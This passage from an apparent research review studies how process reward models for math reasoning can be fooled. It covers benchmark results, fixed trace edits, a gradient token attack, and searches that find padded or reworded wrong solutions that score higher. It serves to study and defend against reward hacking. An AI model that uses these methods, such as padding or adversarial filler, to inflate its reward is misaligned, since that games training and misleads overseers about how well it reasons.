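Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. Maximin search may have lost less partly because the algorithm raises $B$ when the step scores vary more, as they do with added noise. A higher $B$ makes the search rely less on the scores and more on keeping its options different.

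## Tests that edit a reasoning trace in fixed ways

Formulas and search experiments show how a PRM's errors can do damage, but not which errors real PRMs make. Researchers can test for these errors directly by changing a finished reasoning trace in a known way and comparing the scores before and after. A *correctness-preserving edit*, such as swapping two independent steps, should leave the score the same, and an edit that breaks the solution should lower it. These tests take little compute because they don't require training a policy or searching for weak spots.

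### What error-finding benchmarks measure

The standard PRM benchmarks instead measure how well a PRM finds the errors in a fixed set of solutions. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open language models to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first wrong step in each. Three annotators had to agree, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of five annotators agreed. Steps after the first error have no label, since it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a wrong number counts as correct.

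Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained wrong steps on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Rewarding only the final answer would therefore reinforce a lot of bad reasoning on the hardest problems, but the PRMs also did worst on those problems. The F1 score of Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH.

A PRM can do well on ProcessBench and still be easy to exploit. The benchmark's solutions contain ordinary mistakes by language models that nobody selected or trained to earn high PRM scores. Scoring on the benchmark also reduces each step score to right or wrong. If a change of wording lifts a step from 0.6 to 0.95, that classification may not change, but the reward grows by more than half. ProcessBench also doesn't label the steps after the first error, though they still earn reward if a designer adds up or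 averages the step scores. Shihab and Afrin make the same general point that tests of error-finding and ranking do not measure what happens when someone builds traces to raise the PRM's score.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an edit test. It took correct solutions from PRM800K and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them to contain particular faults. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine categories, one of which contains only correct solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes sound. The benchmark's score combines F1 on correct steps with F1 on wrong ones, and random guessing scores 50.

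Redundancy, where the planted fault is an unnecessary step, is the category that matters most for padding. Humans scored 80.2 on it, while the 14 PRMs averaged 50.5, and Qwen's 7- and 72-billion-parameter models scored 49.0 and 50.4. The scores that PRMs assign therefore do little to discourage padding, though this isn't quite a failure at what PRMs are built to do, since a redundant step is usually correct.

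Several PRMs also tended to accept wrong steps. One of RLHFlow's models correctly classified 95% of correct steps but only 13% of wrong ones. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model appears to have the opposite bias, since it correctly classified 30.1% of correct steps and 79.7% of wrong ones. However, that row may be unreliable, because the same table lists the model's overall score as 36.2, while the main results list it as 65.1.

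Song and colleagues also compared seven PRMs' benchmark scores with their results in best-of-8 selection and found almost no relation (a rank correlation of −0.05). Math-Shepherd's model had the lowest benchmark score and the second-best selection result. There could still be a relation, since the comparison covers only seven models and their selection results span only 2.4 points. But the finding agrees with the reversal that Zhang and colleagues saw when they compared sources of step labels.

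### PRM-BiasBench

Tiwari and colleagues built PRM-BiasBench by applying eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench traces. Four of these edits should not change the score: rephrasing a step, making it wordier, making it terser, and reordering its parts. In one reordering example, the original step starts with Josh's 2 apples, adds 2 more, and ends with the total of 4. The edited step puts the total first and the reason after it.

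The researchers class the other four edits as changes to the meaning, which should lower the score:

- **Swapped question.** The trace stays the same, but the question above it is an unrelated one.
- **Changed numbers.** The question now puts Jeff's work 8 miles away, while the trace still has him walk 3.
- **Hallucination.** A step gains a baseless assumption, such as that two unknowns are both greater than 20.
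- **Deleted question.** The PRM sees only the trace.

They scored the edited traces with two PRMs, each with 7 billion parameters. As the trace score, they used the minimum step score for Qwen's model, which looks for the first error, and the last step score for Skywork's, which estimates the chance of success. The table gives the mean change in trace score.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
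| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapped question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Hallucination | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Deleted question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Scores were stable under rewording, but the test had little chance of detecting a rewording that inflates the score of a mediocre trace, which is the kind a policy would benefit from. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a mean fall of 0.85 is possible only if the original traces averaged at least 0.85. If the rewording edits started from similar traces, most of Qwen's scores had almost no room to rise.

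The way the edits were checked may also have biased the results. GPT-4o made the edits and then checked them, and the researchers inspected by hand the pairs whose scores had changed by more than 0.5. Faulty edits were therefore more likely to be removed if they caused a large change in score. This makes the PRMs look more stable under rewording. It also makes them look less sensitive to corruptions, because some harmless edits that shouldn't change the score remain in the test. The paper doesn't report how many pairs the inspection removed, so the effect could be negligible.

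#### Which PRM catches a swapped question?

The paper's main text and appendix give conflicting results for swapped questions. According to the main text, Skywork's PRM reliably penalises the swap, with score changes clustering around −0.8, while the score from Qwen's PRM mostly stays high. In the appendix table, however, Qwen's PRM has the larger mean fall.

A difference between averages and typical cases can't fully explain the conflict. The table gives Skywork a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of the traces can have lost 0.8 or more, far too few to call such a drop reliable. Qwen's figures (a mean of −0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.35) would fit a PRM that misses the swap about half the time. At least one of the two accounts must be wrong for Skywork, so the study doesn't show which model is better at detecting the swap. If the table is right, neither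 is good at it, because a solution to a different problem should score close to zero.

The appendix is similarly inconsistent about hallucinations. According to a figure caption, Qwen's PRM misses them, but the table shows a mean fall in score of 0.78. The main text describes two clusters of score changes, one near −1 and one near 0, which is compatible with the table if the cluster near 0 holds roughly a sixth of the traces.

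#### Do PRMs only detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues' figures for Qwen's model don't support their conclusion, in a summary for general readers, that current PRMs "act more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers". Changing the numbers in the question leaves the trace exactly as fluent, so a fluency detector would give it the same score, but the score from Qwen's model fell by 0.85, nearly as far as it could. The hallucinated assumptions were also fluent, and they lowered the score by 0.78.

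The description fits Skywork's PRM better, since its score fell by only 0.15 for a hallucination. But that PRM works as a value model, which estimates the chance of a right answer. In the example about unknowns greater than 20, the step includes the assumption and then continues the calculation. If later steps never use the assumption, the answer is still right, so a value model's score should fall only slightly. The edit tests whether a PRM checks each step, which Skywork's was not built to do.

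In an earlier version of the study, Tiwari and colleagues concluded more cautiously that PRMs "can overlook logical errors when trajectories maintain a fluent structure". The table supports that conclusion, but the stronger claim depends on their optimisation experiments, in which a policy or a search algorithm searches for whatever the PRM overlooks.

### How much the question matters

Qwen's PRM reacted strongly to changed numbers, much less to a completely different question, and hardly at all to a missing question. This order seems backwards, since a different question makes the solution more wrong than a few changed numbers do.

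In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had already found the same order in Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. They sampled 32 solutions per question, altered the question, and measured how much the last step's score changed. Deleting the question had the smallest effect and changing its numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K. This may be because a question about Jeff's 8-mile walk directly contradicts a trace about his 3-mile walk, while a question about ropes shares fewer details with the trace that could conflict. A PRM that detects contradictions between nearby text would behave this way.

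Xu and colleagues then had the reward models select solutions without showing them the right question. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of problems. The Skywork PRMs chose among solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and RLHFlow's chose among solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| PRM | No selection | Right question | No question | Swapped question |
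|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| RLHFlow 8B, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the PRMs kept most of the gain from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and do not verify that it follows from the problem.

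The evidence allows a milder reading. Solutions usually restate the numbers they use, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. All the candidates also answer the same question, so a human marker could probably rank them fairly well without seeing it. The PRMs clearly use the question when there is one, because a wrong question removed most or all of the gain for the two larger models.

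The remaining weakness is that a PRM that relies on internal coherence will tend to overrate solutions that misread the problem or solve an easier one, since these can be perfectly coherent. A policy can produce such solutions during training.

Xu and colleagues also deleted steps. Scores changed most when only the final answer was left, which they interpret as a sign that the models depend on familiar patterns of reasoning. This is weak evidence of a fault, because a bare answer gives a PRM very little to assess, so its score should change. The paper also reports only the size of the changes, not their direction.

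### Inserting and moving whole steps

*EST-PRM* covers changes to the number and order of steps in a trace, which PRM-BiasBench leaves unchanged. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems. For half of the solutions, they had the model alter one step near the middle and carry the mistake through to a wrong answer. In a manual check of 200 corrupted traces, 98% kept the style of the original, so a PRM could not simply recognise them by their appearance. Removing unusable cases left 4,687 traces.

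They applied three edits, none of which should change the score:

- **Step insertion** adds steps that summarise or restate the work so far, using a handful of templates.
- **Step reordering** moves whole steps, as long as no step uses a quantity before another step has defined it. One version reverses the order where possible. The others move the highest-scoring movable step to the front or the back.
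- **Confidence phrases** put words such as "Clearly" or "By definition" in front of each step.

Because two versions of the reordering consult the PRM's own scores, they go slightly beyond a fixed edit.

The study tested five PRMs and, for comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to act as a strict reviewer. It measured the *score-inflation rate*, which is the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value, and the *correlation loss*, which is the drop in correlation between score and correctness after the edit. Either can occur without the other. For example, an edit that raises every score by the same amount can inflate scores without changing the correlation.

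In this table, each edit's column gives the correlation loss, followed by the inflation rate.

| Model | Correlation before | Step insertion | Step reordering | Confidence phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |
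| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.010; – | 0.014; – | 0.006; – |

The PRMs have different weak points. Restating the work so far raised the scores of nearly half the traces under Qwen's model, while Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's models were more sensitive to the order of steps. Confidence phrases had little effect on any model's scores. RLHFlow's model looks the most robust, but its scores had so little to do with correctness even before the edits that the edits could hardly make them worse.

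The Llama critic was hardly affected, and its original correlation was not far below those of the PRMs. But its prompt allows only a score of 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise, so small disturbances that would shift a PRM's score often can't change the critic's. The study reports no inflation rates for the critic.

#### What an inflation rate of 47.6% means

The 10% threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts but a larger rise from 0.85 to 0.93 doesn't. A trace that starts above 0.91 can't count, because its score would have to exceed 1. Since the inflated traces must have started lower, and half of the original solutions contained a planted error, many of the inflated ones were probably wrong, which is the worst case for training. This is a guess, because the study doesn't report separate rates for correct and incorrect solutions.

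The rate also doesn't show the size or direction of the average change. For Math-Shepherd, step insertion inflated 22.4% of the scores but lowered the mean by 0.027. Reordering inflated 32.8% and raised the mean by only 0.021. The edits raise some scores and lower others, so a policy would gain only by learning which traces score higher after an edit.

#### Checks on the edits

The researchers also inserted neutral filler to check whether any added text would have the same effect. With Math-Shepherd's PRM, filler lowered the correlation by 0.012, compared with 0.128 for restatements. The paper calls the filler effect statistically insignificant, although its own interval of plus or minus 0.005 excludes zero. Either way, the difference is large enough to show that the PRM responds to restatements in particular, and not just to a longer trace. The researchers also planned a second control,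 reordering steps at random without regard to their dependencies, but the paper gives no result for it. That result would have shown how much of the reordering effect comes from the order itself.

Three annotators examined 500 edited traces without knowing which edit each had received. They judged an edit invalid if it had damaged the answer or the reasoning. They found 3.6% of the insertions, 1.1% of the confidence phrases and 11.3% of the reorderings invalid. The reorderings failed mostly because the software had misjudged which steps depend on which.

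The researchers removed the traces that annotators flagged, but the annotators checked only a sample. About one in nine of the unchecked reorderings may still be broken. A PRM should score those lower, but the study still labels them by their original answers, so the lower scores would count as correlation loss. Some of Math-Shepherd's 0.152 loss may therefore come from correctly lowered scores. Broken reasoning shouldn't raise a score, though, so it doesn't explain the 32.8% inflation rate.

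### Why the two studies disagree

Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording and reordering a trace hardly changes PRM scores, while *EST-PRM* found that similar-sounding edits change them a lot. Both studies tested Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM. Most of the difference probably comes from how the studies edited the traces and combined the step scores.

PRM-BiasBench reorders phrases within a step and makes steps wordier without splitting them. *EST-PRM* moves whole steps and adds new ones. Moving a step changes the preceding text used to score that step and any steps it moves past. Adding a step changes the preceding text for later steps and also adds another step score to the trace score calculation.

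How an added step's score affects the overall score depends on the aggregation rule. *EST-PRM* took the mean of the step scores for all five PRMs, while Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum for Qwen's model. In the earlier padding example, three extra steps raised the mean from 0.667 to 0.783 but left the minimum at 0.3. The mean rose by more than 17%, enough to count as inflation in *EST-PRM*, so the same step scores make the PRM look fragile under the mean but robust under the minimum.

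Averaging the step scores may also explain why Qwen's PRM had a correlation of only 0.434 before any edit, despite its strong results on ProcessBench. If all ten steps of a trace score 0.95, lowering one to 0.05 reduces the minimum to 0.05 but the mean only to 0.86, so a right and a wrong solution end up with similar mean scores.

Shihab and Afrin provide some direct support for this explanation. In their search for edits that make an answer wrong but still raise Qwen's score, padding succeeded 44 times with mean aggregation and once with minimum aggregation. Both also co-wrote *EST-PRM*, so this is not independent confirmation, but unlike the other two studies, theirs compares aggregation rules on the same PRM.

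The starting scores probably contribute as well. Qwen's scores in PRM-BiasBench began near the top of the scale, while *EST-PRM* deliberately included many wrong traces whose scores had room to rise.

A simple experiment could separate these causes: apply both sets of edits to the same traces, record the step scores, and compute the trace score under each rule. Until someone does this, *EST-PRM*'s inflation rates are best taken as results for particular PRMs combined with the mean, and they don't carry over to the minimum. A reinforcement learning run that sums the step scores would be more exposed to insertion than one that averages them, because even a low-scoring extra step raises the sum.

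### Code, tools and images

Research on PRMs in other subjects has mostly produced error-finding benchmarks. For programming, *ReCode* (2025) introduces a test in which a reward model must tell better from worse reasoning about the same problem. It leaves out cases where the code doesn't implement the stated reasoning, because a sound plan can fail over a missing import and a flawed one can pass the tests by luck.

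*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) measures how well general language models judge statements about a program's state partway through its execution. GPT-4o was right 72.6% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model 64.8%. A Python interpreter can check the same statements by running the program, so this kind of step doesn't need a learned judge. The free-form reasoning between those statements still needs another kind of supervision.

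For agents that use software tools, *ToolPRMBench* (2026) gives the PRM a task's history and two possible next actions, one correct and one incorrect, and tests whether it can tell them apart. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses labels of +1, 0 and −1, much like PRM800K's positive, neutral and negative, and gives redundant reasoning a 0. Unlike a PRM with only "correct" and "incorrect" labels, one trained on these labels could in principle withhold reward from padding. Neither benchmark tests whether editing a trace changes the score when it shouldn't.

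PRMs that judge reasoning about images have an extra weakness, because a step can be logically sound but rest on something that isn't in the picture. *VisualPRM* (2025) introduced a PRM for this setting and VisualProcessBench, a benchmark that tests how well models find wrong steps. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show this PRM rewarding a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that the image doesn't contain. They also report that misread images account for most step errors in VisualProcessBench.

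In their remedy, the language model lists the visual facts that each step relies on. A second model extracts facts from the image separately, and a program compares the two lists. If they disagree, the program moves the scores of all steps that depend on the image towards neutral. The method scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench with a PRM trained for the purpose, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM.

Wang and colleagues then corrupted the extracted facts by increasing amounts, and performance fell steadily. This shows that the scores depend on the visual evidence. The deleted-question tests failed to find this kind of dependence in text PRMs.

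However, the edit changed the evidence, not the solution, and nobody trained a policy against the scores. In training, the method would have an obvious gap, because the language model itself labels which steps depend on the image, and any step it labels independent skips the check. Shrinking a score towards neutral when the list of visual facts looks unreliable could also reduce the penalty for a bad step.

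### From a fixed edit to a training run

A fixed edit can prove that a weakness exists, but whether a policy will find it in training depends on several other things, starting with whether the policy can make the edit. A policy can insert summaries, rearrange steps and add "clearly", but it can't change or delete the question. Tests that edit the question therefore only show what affects a PRM's scores. The closest a policy can come to those edits is to answer an easier question than the one in the prompt.

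The policy also has to produce the edit on its own during training. Suppose that GRPO samples eight flawed answers with the step scores from the padding example, and one of them ends with three restatements that score 0.9 each. If step scores are averaged, that answer gets 0.78 and the others get 0.67, so training makes the restatements more likely. If the policy never writes restatements, training can't reinforce them. If solving the problem properly earns more reward, the policy may learn to do that first. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also discourages unusual text. None of the studies measured how often an ordinary policy produces the edits they tested, which would be an easy way to judge how urgent each weakness is.

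Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a PRM is robust either, because they contain only the edits that researchers thought of. In PRM-BiasBench, Qwen's PRM was insensitive to all four harmless rewordings and sharply lowered its scores for changed numbers and invented assumptions. But a policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against the same PRM earned a perfect score by writing only a one-sentence promise to solve the problem step by step, which is unlike any of the benchmark's eight edits.

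## Tests that search for high-scoring wrong traces

A tester can let an algorithm try many changes to a trace and keep those that raise the PRM's score while the answer stays wrong, instead of choosing the edits in advance. This is closer to reinforcement learning, which also reinforces whatever scores well, but it takes much less compute because it doesn't require training a language model.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, concludes that fixed tests may understate how often a policy produces wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning, but nearly all the error rates the review collects come from a fixed set of outputs, while a policy's outputs keep changing during training. One verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker language model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

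Finding a high-scoring wrong trace proves that the PRM has a weakness, but failing to find one could mean either that the PRM is robust or that the search was poor.

### A gradient attack on the input tokens

A neural network's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to find a string of tokens that raises a PRM's score when added to wrong solutions. They used the same string for every solution in a batch, so it could not work by correcting a particular mistake. The search maximises

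$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(x_j+a)\;-\;\lambda H(a),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the flawed traces with their questions, $a$ is the added string, $S$ is the trace score, and $H$ is an optional penalty with weight $\lambda$.

Gradients require an input that can change smoothly, which tokens can't, but a language model represents each token as a vector of numbers. The simplest attack adjusts those numbers freely and leaves out the last term. A single free vector substantially raised the scores of Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. This result has little bearing on training, because a policy can only write real tokens and the vector need not match one.

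To obtain real tokens, the researchers gave each of $k$ positions a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and penalised the total entropy:

$$H(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{w} p_i(w)\,\log\frac{1}{p_i(w)},$$

where $p_i(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at position $i$.

A position's entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations, so the search can blend tokens at first but has to settle on one token per position by the end. If 100 positions were each still split between two tokens, the final penalty would be 6.9, far more than any possible gain in a score that cannot exceed 1. Gumbel-softmax lets gradients pass through the random choice of a token by replacing it with a smooth approximation.

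Tiwari and colleagues optimised the tokens on 8 flawed traces for AIME 2024 problems, then added the same tokens to 8 traces from AIME 2025. For Skywork's PRMs, they used the last step's score as the trace's score and put the tokens after the solution. For Qwen's, they used the lowest step score and put the tokens between the question and the solution, because text after a faulty step can't change that step's score. The table gives the best mean score on the 2024 traces and the mean score on the 2025 traces.

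| PRM | Added tokens | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0 | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| | 1 | 0.289 | 0.335 |
| | 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| | 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 |
| Skywork 7B | 0 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
| | 1 | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| | 50 | 0.352 | 0.389 |
| | 100 | 0.346 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0 | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| | 1 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
| | 50 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
| | 100 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

The attack on the smaller Skywork model clearly worked, and the tokens raised scores almost as much on new problems as on the old ones. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

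The aggregation rule made the attack easier because it used the last score as the score for the whole trace. The search added its text at the end, so it only had to make that text end with a high score, however low the PRM scored the flawed steps before it. The added text could not have raised the trace's minimum score.

The same method raised the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's scores by at most about 0.07. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model's size, which is plausible, but the search did slightly worse with 100 tokens than with 50, and adding its best single token gave a lower score than adding none. The test used one random seed and eight traces, so it is hard to tell whether this PRM is more robust or the search was unlucky.

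#### The basin-volume measure

Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether the high scores depended on one exact string. They changed the token sequence slightly in different ways, plotted the resulting scores as a surface, and measured the volume under it. For the smaller Skywork model with 100 tokens, the volume was 1.495 around the optimised string and 0.689 around a random one, a ratio of 2.2. They interpret the larger volume as a sign of a wide peak that is easy to exploit.

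Volume is an awkward measure of this because it grows with both the height of the surface and the width of the peak. A broad area of middling scores can have the same volume as a narrower area of high ones. The largest volume in the study, 1.570, belongs to Qwen's model, on which the attack failed. A wide peak also matters less to a policy than it might seem, because the policy explores text it is already fairly likely to write and may never produce anything like an odd string of connectives.

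### Does Qwen's model resist the attack?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Qwen's PRM resists optimisation entirely, because its mean score on the 2024 traces fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with 100 added tokens. They suggest that scoring each trace by its lowest-scoring step protects the model, since raising one step's score lowers others.

This explanation doesn't work as it stands. The search was maximising the minimum step score, so it should have rejected any string that lowered that minimum by pushing down another step's score. Yet after 1,000 iterations with 100 tokens to choose, it had found nothing that scored as well as the unchanged trace. It should at least have found a harmless string that kept the score near 0.658, unless any text between the question and the solution lowers the score this much. A tester could check that by inserting a few ordinary sentences.

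This kind of mistake has a well-known precedent in adversarial machine learning. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences meant to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by adding randomness or steps that have no proper derivative. After adapting their attacks, the researchers broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partially.

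Using the minimum step score could cause a milder form of this problem. Its gradient depends only on the lowest-scoring step, so each update ignores the other steps, and a different step may be lowest at the next update. A possible remedy, based on one of the adapted attacks, is to compute the gradient from a smooth approximation of the minimum but still judge the result by the real minimum.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of hidden gradients, and several fit the results for Qwen:

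- **More freedom doesn't help.** The search did no better with 50 tokens (0.354) than with one (0.355).
- **Random choices do as well.** With one token, the basin volume was 1.420 around both the optimised token and a random one.
- **An attack without gradients does better.** The policy that Tiwari and colleagues later trained against this PRM reached a perfect score using only the scores. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the policy could write a whole new trace, while the token search had to leave the flawed solution in place.

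These signs are grounds for suspicion but aren't conclusive. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases of hidden gradients.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that gradients are less useful for attacking text than images because text is discrete, and that people are still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs to language models. Gumbel-softmax did poorly in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), which compared three methods of finding a prompt that makes GPT-2 write a chosen three-token phrase. On phrases that at least one method produced, an attack based on Gumbel-softmax succeeded 4% of the time, and the best method 58%. Producing an exact phrase is harder than raising a score slightly, and Gumbel-softmax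 did work against the smaller Skywork model. Still, its failure against one PRM is weak evidence that other attacks would fail too.

Before taking a failed search as evidence that no attack exists, testers can check whether the search method finds attacks that are known to exist. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes using brute force to find those known attacks. For Qwen's PRM, a tester could check every one-token attack by scoring all of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary on the eight traces. If any token scored above 0.355, the gradient search missed the best one, and if any scored above 0.658, the PRM is open to a one-token attack.

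A search that uses only scores would avoid the gradient problem. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to attack a leading outcome reward model with 8 billion parameters. An attacking model wrote text, a fixed rule scrambled its tokens into gibberish, and the reward model scored the result. Reference answers by GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average, and random tokens scored −3.4. After training, the attacking model's gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 samples scored higher than the reference answer to the same prompt.

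Testing with only random tokens would have made this reward model look robust. Text length also mattered. In another version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens scored below the reference answers on average, and the score jumped only when the reward model was given all 2,048. Outcome reward models may differ from PRMs in this respect, but the result suggests that a limit of 100 tokens may be too low.

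### Searching among readable edits

Shihab and Afrin used only the PRM's scores to search for human-readable edits to correct solutions. They looked for *correctness-flipping exploits*, edits that make the final answer wrong but still raise the trace score. Shihab was also lead author on *EST-PRM*, and the newer study uses some of that paper's edits as starting points. *EST-PRM*'s edits kept the answer the same and so should have left the score unchanged, whereas edits that make the answer wrong should lower it.

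Let $q(x)$ be 1 if the answer in trace $x$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $S$ be the trace score. The gain from an edit $\tau$ is

$$\ell(x,\tau)=\mathbf 1\{q(x)=1,\;q(\tau(x))=0\}\times\max\{0,\;S(\tau(x))-S(x)\}.$$

The first factor is 1 only if the edit turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a correct trace has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.8. An edit makes the last step wrong, which lowers its score to 0.4, and adds five steps of "checking" that score 0.95 each. The mean rises to 0.856, so the edit is an exploit with a gain of 0.056 when traces are scored by their mean. It isn't an exploit when they are scored by their minimum, which falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

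The search covers five types of edit, each in five sizes, which makes a grid of 25 cells.

| Type of edit | What it does | What grows with size |
|---|---|---|
| Confident conclusion | Gives a wrong answer and an unjustified, confident conclusion | Length of the conclusion |
| Verification padding | Adds fluent checks or restatements around the wrong answer | Number of checks |
| Authoritative wrapper | Surrounds the wrong answer with formal, certain language | Density of that language |
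| Nearby overwrite | Changes only the final number | Distance from the right number |
| Repeated assertion | Repeats the wrong answer | Number of repetitions |

An ordinary search for the largest gain tends to return many variants of one trick. To find more varied edits, Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best example found in each cell of a grid. For each trace, the search starts with one edit of each type. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, changes the edit's type or moves its size up or down one level, and scores the result. The new edit is kept if its cell is empty or if its gain is larger than that of the edit already there. The search scores 45 edits per trace under each aggregation rule, made up of the 5 starting edits and 40 variations.

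### How often it worked and by how much

In their main experiment, Shihab and Afrin attacked Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, which had seemed to resist the gradient attack. They sampled 120 solutions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500 and attacked those whose answers passed an exact check.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions attacked | 107 | 82 |
| Exploits under the mean | 44 | 41 |
| Largest gain under the mean | 0.294 | 0.232 |
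| Share of problems with an exploit (mean) | 16.8% | 23.2% |
| 95% interval for that share | 10.3–24.3% | 14.6–32.9% |
| Exploits under the minimum | 1 | 19 |

The share of problems with an exploit is more informative than the number of exploits, because several of the 44 exploits are variants on the same problem. Only 18 of the 107 GSM8K problems had an exploit. Many of the score gains were small, and the edit raised the score by more than 0.05 on only 9 problems and by more than 0.2 on 3.

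On GSM8K, using the minimum step score left 1 exploit instead of 44, which suggests that it almost eliminates the problem. On MATH-500 it left 19, but the largest gained only 0.020, so on harder problems the minimum mainly makes exploits smaller. Appending steps can never raise the minimum, but these edits also replace the final answer. If the original last step had the lowest score, a wrong replacement that sounds better can raise the minimum slightly.

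These results fit the gradient attack better than they might seem to. In both studies, adding text to a flawed solution did little to raise the minimum of Qwen's step scores. When Shihab and Afrin averaged the same PRM's step scores instead, simple edits worked on about one problem in six. The apparent resistance therefore comes at least partly from using the minimum, and a designer who averages the step scores doesn't get that benefit.

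#### Padding does the work

The edits combine a wrong answer, extra steps and confident wording, so a control experiment tested which of these matters. It used five edits with no deceptive wording, each of which added 2 to the final number to make the answer wrong. Three also damaged the working, by changing an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping two numbers in a calculation. The other two added padding, either contentless filler or a restatement of the goal.

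The control produced 47 exploits, all from the two kinds of padding. Adding steps that score above the average can therefore raise the mean enough to hide a wrong answer, as the padding formula predicts, even if the added text doesn't argue for that answer. The paper compares the number of exploits but not their sizes, so deceptive wording might still make the gain larger.

This is worrying for training, because filler is much easier for a policy to write than a persuasive false argument.

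#### Tiny gains and false zeros

One of RLHFlow's PRMs gave a very different result. On the GSM8K problems, the search found 645 exploits under the mean and 675 under the minimum, with at least one in every cell of the grid, but the largest gain was only 0.005. Shihab and Afrin treat this as a sign that the PRM is not severely exploitable, since any sensible threshold would exclude such small gains.

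That is reasonable if a score has to pass some fixed threshold, but here only a rise in the score counts as an exploit. A useless PRM that gave every trace the same score would therefore have no exploits. In at least 645 cases, RLHFlow's model scored a wrong answer slightly higher than the right one it replaced, where a good PRM would have scored it much lower. This matches the PRMBench results, where one of RLHFlow's models accepted most wrong steps.

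Small score gains can also matter in training. The usual version of GRPO divides each answer's lead over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A tiny lead therefore becomes a normal-sized reward if all eight answers to a question score within 0.005 of one another, but has little effect if the scores are more spread out. A threshold for ignoring small gains should therefore depend on how much the scores of a policy's own answers vary.

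Shihab and Afrin also scored each PRM's exploits with the other PRM. All of Qwen's exploits raised RLHFlow's score at least slightly, and 93% of RLHFlow's raised Qwen's. The 93% figure is hard to reconcile with the direct search against Qwen's PRM, which found only 44 exploits using the same grid and problems. If the figure covered all 645 RLHFlow exploits, about 600 of them would work against Qwen's PRM. The transfer test may have used a small subset.

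The software failed to read the step scores of a third PRM, from Skywork, and returned zero for every trace, so the PRM appeared to have no exploits. Shihab and Afrin reported the failure and rightly left the result out of their comparisons. This extreme case shows why a search should be tested on a PRM with a known exploit before anyone trusts its failure to find one.

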